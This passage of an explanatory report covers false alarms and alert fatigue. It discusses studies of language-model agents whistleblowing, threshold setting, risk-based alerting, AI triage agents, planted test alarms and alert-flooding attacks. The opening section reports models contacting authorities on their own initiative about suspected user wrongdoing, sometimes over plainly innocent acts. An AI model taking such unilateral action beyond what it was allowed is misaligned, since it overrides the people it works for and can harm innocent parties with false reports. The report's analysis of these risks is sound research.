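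Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model said that it would "frequently" take bold action of this kind when its users were engaged in serious wrongdoing, it had access to a command line, and it had been given an instruction such as to take initiative. The card gave no rate. According to O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, researchers had reproduced the behaviour in other companies' models, but O'Reilly knew of no case outside research.

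*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that reporting rates differed widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised its rate substantially. Giving it a more complex task lowered the rate, as did adding more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it other obvious things to do. A single reporting rate for a model therefore means little, because one line in its instructions can change the rate a lot.

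These tests mostly measure how often models report when there is something to report. Their behaviour in harmless cases is more relevant to false alarms. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced a tool for testing models automatically, included scenarios in which a company did something that sounded suspicious but was plainly innocent, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Models sometimes tried to report these too. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding more to the pattern of a whistleblowing story than to any harm.

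Even a low rate of such mistakes would produce many false reports across millions of tasks. Suppose models handle 100 million office tasks a month, and one in 100,000 involves serious wrongdoing. If the models report 90% of those and wrongly report one in 10,000 of the rest, the authorities would receive 900 true reports and about 10,000 false ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both told their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct without permission could be right in principle, after the model has exhausted other options. But it asks Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the company's public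 rules for its models, told them not to enforce laws or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

### Whether a model should raise the alarm itself

The best argument for letting models contact the authorities is that the person who would otherwise receive the alarm may be the one committing the crime. If a model detects faked safety data and alerts only the executive who faked it, the alarm protects nobody. When a company uses AI for work that employees used to do, there may also be no employee who could notice the crime and report it. And a person may read the alarm too late.

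Mike Loukides, who wrote the O'Reilly essay, doubts that anyone could write rules for every situation a model might encounter. He also expects that once legislators know a model can inform the police, they will insist that it does.

One reason to send every alarm through a person is that the model usually has only the files and messages that someone gave it. It may be unable to phone a colleague and ask why the data changed, and it may not know whether the situation is real, as in the vending machine and practice form cases. Someone could also exploit a model that reports automatically by planting forged evidence in a rival's files so that the rival's own software calls the police. If the report is false, the police have no witness to question, and it is unclear who should answer for the mistake.

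On present evidence, the second case is stronger, mainly because models have tried to report innocent acts and nobody has published how often they would do so in ordinary work. That case is weakest when the user is the suspect. A company could partly address this weakness by letting the model alert someone independent of the user, such as a compliance officer, who could then decide whether to involve the authorities.

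But having a person in the chain doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, since the ship case involved a human analyst. A reviewer who sees only a model's finished report is in much the same position as the officers who received the ship report. To catch an error, the reviewer needs the original evidence and enough time to read it. A queue of 10,900 reports a month, 10,000 of them false, would leave little time for each.

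## What reduces false alarms and fatigue, and what each remedy costs

The simplest way to shorten the alarm queue is to raise the detector's threshold. A manager works out how many alarms the team can investigate properly in the hours it has, and engineers set the threshold to produce about that many.

### Thresholds set to staff capacity

*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a system that warns when a cancer patient's symptoms are likely to get worse, with alarms limited to 10% of treatments. For nausea, 28.5% of the alarms were right, about three times the 9.2% expected from random alarms. At that limit, however, the alarms caught only 34.5% of the cases.

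The system covered nine symptoms, and its alarms together came before 36% of treatments. The researchers tried two ways to cut the total to 10%. Giving each symptom an equal share kept some alarms for every symptom but caught fewer cases. Applying a single risk threshold to all nine removed every alarm for nausea and anxiety. An agency that used one probability threshold for every kind of threat could likewise lose all its alarms for the rarest kind, which may be the most dangerous.

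Raising the alarm threshold leads to fewer additional missed events when the detector separates real events from harmless ones well. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tested software that uses a motion sensor to detect a person getting out of bed. Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.70 cut false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour but also lowered detection from 94.1% to 87.0%.

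A threshold that keeps false alarms manageable for the staff today may not do so next month. Canale chose thresholds on three simulated periods to allow ten false alarms a day, then tested them on seven others. Depending on the system, two to four of the seven exceeded the limit. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, one system's detection rate within the limit fell from 62% to 32%. An organisation that grows without hiring more analysts will find a smaller share of attacks, even if its detectors work as well as before.

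### Grouping and risk-based alerting

Grouping related alerts saves time without discarding any of them. An analyst can review fifty alerts about one laptop as a single case. But the whole group gets one verdict, so an analyst who finds the first few alerts harmless may close the case even though it includes an alert about a real threat.

Risk-based alerting, which practitioners first proposed in 2018, combines grouping with scoring. Each alert adds to a running risk score for the user or machine involved, and the system notifies analysts only when the total crosses a limit. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large upload might each be too common to investigate, but all three on one machine in a day could mean an intruder is stealing data. Companies that use the method report large gains. At one, the share of alerts that were true rose from 7% to 33%. These reports may overstate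 the typical benefit, because companies where the method failed have less reason to present their results.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested it systematically. They scored individual alerts instead of users or machines, so that analysts could start at the top of a ranked list and stop when they ran out of time. An alert scored higher if:

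- its rule had a high severity level
- many alerts affected the same machine within about a minute
- several different rules fired there within about an hour
- alerts of its type were rare
- alerts of its type did not recur on a regular schedule.

The researchers used eight sets of alerts from five networks. One set came from a real company and contained 15,060 alerts from a week that included a simulated attack. The others came from test networks with simulated users. For each set, the researchers chose the weights of the five factors using only the other seven sets. On average, ranking by the weighted factors put a true alert above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone and 50% for random order.

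One of the hardest sets had 44 true alerts among 9,186. The top tenth of the ranked list contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts had been sorted by severity. Analysts would still have to read about 920 alerts to find those 43.

The method's main drawback is delay. The best version uses alerts that arrive after the one it is scoring, so it has to wait about half an hour. A version that used only earlier alerts ranked true ones above false ones 75% of the time, which is hardly better than ranking by severity alone. That removes most of the benefit for a team that needs to react at once, though Uetz and colleagues call the loss manageable. Alerts from an attacker who leaves long gaps between steps would also score lower. The results show that the method can shorten the list of alerts, but no analysts took part, so its effect on fatigue is untested.

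### Graded alarms and confidence scores

A graded or "likelihood" alarm, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988, shows roughly how likely a threat is instead of only switching on or off. It might use one signal for "possible" and another for "probable", so that operators can check the possible threats and act immediately on the probable ones.

In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey describe earlier experiments in which three-stage alarms led to better decisions than on-off alarms with a low threshold. People responded differently to each stage and were better at telling true alarms from false ones. The researchers tested whether a fourth stage would help further. It might not, because people could simplify the task by treating two of the stages alike.

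When threats are very rare, even the top grade of alarm can be mostly false. Suppose the detector from the earlier threshold table, which monitors 10 million events a day with one threat among them, labels events "probable" if they pass its strictest threshold and "possible" if they pass only the looser one that flags 0.1% of harmless events. About 7% of the "probable" alarms would be real, so the label would be misleading. The "possible" alarms would include about a quarter of the threats, but only one alarm in roughly 42,000 would be real. Operators would soon learn to ignore "possible" alarms and would miss the threats among them.

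Telling people how reliable a machine is can also lead them to raise more false alarms. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people looked for cancers in simulated breast scans with software that marked suspicious areas. Those who knew the software's accuracy raised more false alarms than the others when it was 33% or 66%, and about as many when it was 83%. *The message matters* tested different wordings of the software's message in a similar task. People raised more false alarms when the software flagged a cancer, and describing the cancer as "likely" rather than "present" made no difference.

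*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* reports a much more favourable result, using simulated analysts who followed fixed rules. With the standard display, they escalated any alert that the software scored at 50% or more. The improved display showed scores corrected to match real frequencies and a recommendation to escalate anything above 9.1%, on the assumption that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. With one of the two classifiers tested, misses fell from 27,400 to 77, and false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007.

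Most of that gain probably comes from the lower threshold. The display also had a safety rule that escalated uncertain alerts scoring between 45% and 55%, but it can't have changed anything, because those alerts were already above the 9.1% threshold. The simulation gives good reason to consider the harm of a miss, but it can't show how a tired analyst would react to the new display.

### AI agents that investigate first

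An AI agent can search the logs around an alert before anyone reads it, then close the alert or pass it on with a summary. In 2026 tests, results varied widely with the model and the design.

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built at Amazon on 794 cases. They created the cases by taking 129 patterns from real incidents and replaying variations of them in dedicated cloud accounts. For comparison, they used operational data from other cases to estimate how well experienced analysts do under time pressure. In a smaller test, described in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) ran each of four inexpensive models 100 times on logs from one attack and 100 times on logs from a harmless period.

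| Who or what judged the alerts | Attacks wrongly closed | Harmless alerts correctly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analysts, as estimated by Begimher and colleagues | 10–15% | 70–80% |
| Amazon's agent | 2.9% (14 of 475) | 73% |
| Tsegai and colleagues' multi-agent system | 3.1% (7 of 225) | 99% |
| GPT-5, in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 4% (2 of 50) | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 14% (7 of 50) | 64% |
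| GPT-5-mini, in Eilertsen and colleagues' test | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-mini always detected the attack but also always labelled the harmless period "uncertain", so it would have saved analysts no work. Without the step that searched the logs, none of the four models ever detected the attack.

The systems performed worse on some kinds of alerts than their averages suggest. Amazon's agent closed only 48% of the harmless alerts about malicious files, probably because it had few logs from inside the machines. The multi-agent system of Tsegai and colleagues was tested on only five attack alerts that did not come from website scans. It wrongly closed four of them, including one in which the attacker had gained extra privileges on a machine, though five alerts are too few to estimate an error rate.

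If an agent closes an alert about a real attack, nobody may ever find out. Suppose an agent with the same error rates as Amazon's handles 10,000 alerts, one of which is real. It would pass about 2,660 to analysts and close the rest, with a 3% chance of closing the real one. If it did, analysts who checked a random 1% of the closed alerts would have a 1% chance of finding it. More than 99.9% of the agent's closures would be correct even if it closed every real alert, so a high share of correct closures doesn't show that an agent catches attacks.

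Software can also repeat a mistake more consistently than people do. When Canale ran the same 169 alerts through a language model a second time, every verdict was the same. A model that misjudges a type of attack may misjudge it every time, whereas one analyst might catch what another has missed.

Fixed limits on what the model may close reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. In Canale's complete system, the highest-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Over three further periods, it missed four attacks.

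Another option is to let the agent gather evidence and leave every closing decision to a person. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two researchers worked as analysts at a university's security centre and built an assistant for it. The assistant can read logs and draft reports but can't change anything. Other analysts tried it for the last four months and reused its output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

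That is a smaller saving than full automation is supposed to bring, but a person still decides on every alert. Those decisions may not always be careful. Reusing a report doesn't show that it was correct, and Banstola and colleagues found that analysts became more comfortable trusting the assistant as they adapted it to their habits, which could encourage automation bias. The assistant's screenshots of each lookup should help, because analysts can check them quickly.

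### Alarm reviews and expiry dates

In a regular alarm review, staff go through the alarms one type at a time, starting with the most frequent, and ask what the person receiving each should do, how quickly, and what would happen if nobody did. They then remove, rewrite or re-rank the alarms that fail this review. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, about 37% of all alerts came from agreed security tests and reports of logging failures, and two changes could have removed them. However, exempting testers' machines from alerts could hide an intruder who took one over. Limiting the exemption to the agreed test dates would make that much less likely.

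An expiry date on each suppression rule prompts staff to review rules that would otherwise tend to accumulate. A centre with 500 suppression rules that each last a year would have to review about ten a week. Some will expire at a bad moment and release a burst of harmless alerts, so the person responsible needs a warning beforehand. Busy staff may also renew every rule without checking it. They could decide better if the software showed how many alerts each suppression rule had hidden and tested whether it would hide the attack that the detection rule is meant to catch.

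Some systems automatically create suppression rules from the alerts that analysts close. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this can gradually widen suppression and create blind spots that an attacker controls. If a tired analyst wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the software may suppress the alert for the next one.

Hospitals have tested changes of this kind. Deborah Whalen and colleagues at Boston Medical Center widened the heart-rate limits and changed other default alarm settings on a heart-monitoring ward. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and the staff reported no resulting harm. The trial compared one ward before and after the change, so it could easily have missed a rare harm.

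A short delay can also help, because many alarms stop by themselves. Matthias Görges and colleagues observed alarms in an intensive care unit and calculated that a 19-second delay would remove 67% of those that staff ignored or that had no effect. Every true alarm would also sound 19 seconds later, which is probably acceptable for a slow fall in blood oxygen but not for a stopped heart.

Meetings alone seem to reduce alarms less. In a randomised trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, staff held short daily discussions about the patients with the most alarms. Alarms fell for those patients, but the overall rate on the wards did not fall significantly.

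### Planted test alarms

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the machine shows that the item was fake. The airport learns how many threats its screeners catch, and the screeners practice finding something they would otherwise almost never see, which addresses the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short sessions with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

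Some of the benefit of planted images may come from making people more willing to say "yes", rather than better at spotting threats. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested how people searching for rare targets responded to false reports about their performance. Those who received bad reports raised more false alarms but were no better at telling targets from harmless items. If planted images work in the same way, they will lead to more searches of innocent people's bags, which is reasonable if a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people.

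Planted alarms take up staff time, and people may learn to recognise the fakes. They can also cause false alarms, as the simulated attack on NORAD's live screens did in 1979 and the exercise in Hawaii did in 2018. A planted alarm should therefore look real to the person being tested but carry a label that everyone further up the chain can see, and it should disappear as soon as that person responds.

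The same method can measure how often an AI agent makes mistakes, which random checks of its closed alerts would rarely find. As with a detector, showing that the agent misses fewer than 1% of attacks would take about 300 varied attacks with no misses.

### Corroboration, reversible actions and cancellation

Requiring independent confirmation before anyone escalates an alarm would stop many false alarms, as two-sensor confirmation did for missile warnings. It would also delay escalation and block some true alarms. If the second source detects 90% of threats, the rule will block one true alarm in ten.

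An agency can limit that loss by requiring more evidence for actions that are harder to undo. One unconfirmed alarm may justify a step that staff can reverse, such as disconnecting a laptop, but an irreversible step should need confirmation. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes software built on this principle. The software gathers data automatically, but a person must approve any change to the network, and each action it proposes must come with instructions for undoing it. It also archives alerts it rates as unimportant for optional review. A busy team will probably never open that archive, so archiving an alert has much the same effect as closing it.

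Pausing an AI agent under OpenAI's 30-minute rule is another reversible first step. But some steps are harder to undo than they look. Foreign observers still know a command aircraft was in the air after it lands, and a teenager is still distressed after his handcuffs come off.

Cancelling an alarm can take much longer than raising it, as it did in Hawaii, and people may not notice the cancellation, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. An agency needs to write a cancellation message in advance and send it to everyone who received the alarm, through the same channel. Anyone about to act on an old alarm should also have to check whether it is still active, which would probably have kept the police away from the school.

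A fast cancellation can also be wrong, and an intruder who gained the ability to cancel alarms could silence a real one. Requiring a second person to approve each cancellation reduces that risk but adds a delay. To keep that delay short, the second person has to be on duty whenever the system can raise an alarm.

### Deliberate flooding

An attacker can use harmless decoys to set off so many alerts that operators are too busy to recognise the real attack. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this an "informational denial-of-service" attack. They modelled how stress, skill and workload affect an operator's attention, and designed software that makes some alerts less noticeable so that operators can finish investigating the others. In simulations of both the attacks and the operators, the software reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20%. However, a real attack could be among the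 alerts it makes less noticeable.

Hoax bomb threats disrupted much of Europe in autumn 2026. *'Death is near'* (2026), a Reuters report, counts more than 8,000 sent to institutions and businesses in about a month. Between 2 and 6 November, hoaxes targeted more than 50 flights by some 15 airlines. On 11 November, about 6,300 schools in Italy, 1,000 in Scotland and 300 in Northern Ireland received threats. People sent these threats by email, so they were not detector errors, but the recipients still had to decide whether to treat them as real.

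At least 300 Italian schools evacuated their pupils after bomb threats, according to Rai, cited in *Thousands of schools face bomb scare across Europe*. But *Schools in Italy, U.K. and Ireland get hoax bomb threats*, from CBS News, reports that Irish police judged the message not credible and did not advise any school to evacuate. After an earlier wave of threats in October, a Belfast principal who suspected a hoax kept the children inside while staff searched every room.

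The authorities had not attributed the threats to any government or group. Italy's defence minister warned against assuming that a foreign state was responsible, and it isn't known whether the senders wanted to wear down responders. By 11 November, Italian schools had received three waves of threats in a month, and staff would probably take a fourth less seriously. The Irish approach of judging a mass email once avoids thousands of separate decisions, but a genuine threat might resemble the hoaxes.

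Raising the threshold is the natural response to a flood of alerts, but it can be what the attacker wants. Suppose a team can examine 200 alerts a day and normally receives 200, one of them real. If an attacker adds 1,800 decoys and the team picks 200 alerts at random, its chance of examining the real one falls to 10%. Raising the threshold until only 200 alerts remain could reduce that chance further, because the attacker can choose decoys that look more alarming than the real attack. The higher threshold may also stay in place after the flood, letting the attacker act later without setting off any alarm. It is safer to treat the flood as a single incident with its own staff, leave the thresholds for other alarms unchanged, and give any emergency change an expiry date.

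### What an overseer should ask for

Someone who supervises an alarm system, such as a minister, a regulator or a company's board, can't read the alerts. They can ask for six measures:

- precision at each severity level
- the share of planted test events that the system missed
- the time from alarm to response
- the share of alerts that no person examined
- the age of the suppressions
- what happened in the cases that staff escalated.

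Any of these can improve while the system gets worse. An invented security centre brings in an AI agent and many new suppressions between one year and the next:

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity alerts that were real | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Planted attacks missed | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Typical time until someone opened a high-severity alert | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
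| Alerts that no person examined | 20% | 70% |
| Suppressions more than a year old | 40 of 200 | 190 of 400 |
| Escalated cases: confirmed, harmless, unsettled | 20, 50, 10 | 16, 6, 8 |

The centre's precision has risen fivefold, and its staff respond more than four times as fast and waste far fewer escalations. But it now misses 30% of planted attacks, up from 10%, a change that chance alone would seldom produce. The fall in confirmed attacks from 20 to 16 may therefore reflect more missed attacks rather than fewer real ones. If there were about 22 real attacks each year, the centre would confirm about 20 by catching 90% of them, but only 15 or 16 by catching 70%. The faster response is also less impressive than it looks, because it covers only the alerts that someone opened.

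The overseer should next ask at which stage each of the 15 missed tests was lost. Suppose suppression rules hid nine, the AI agent closed four and analysts dismissed two. If the rules that hid the nine were all more than a year old, the centre should narrow or remove those rules first and repeat the tests, even though some harmless alerts will return and precision will fall.
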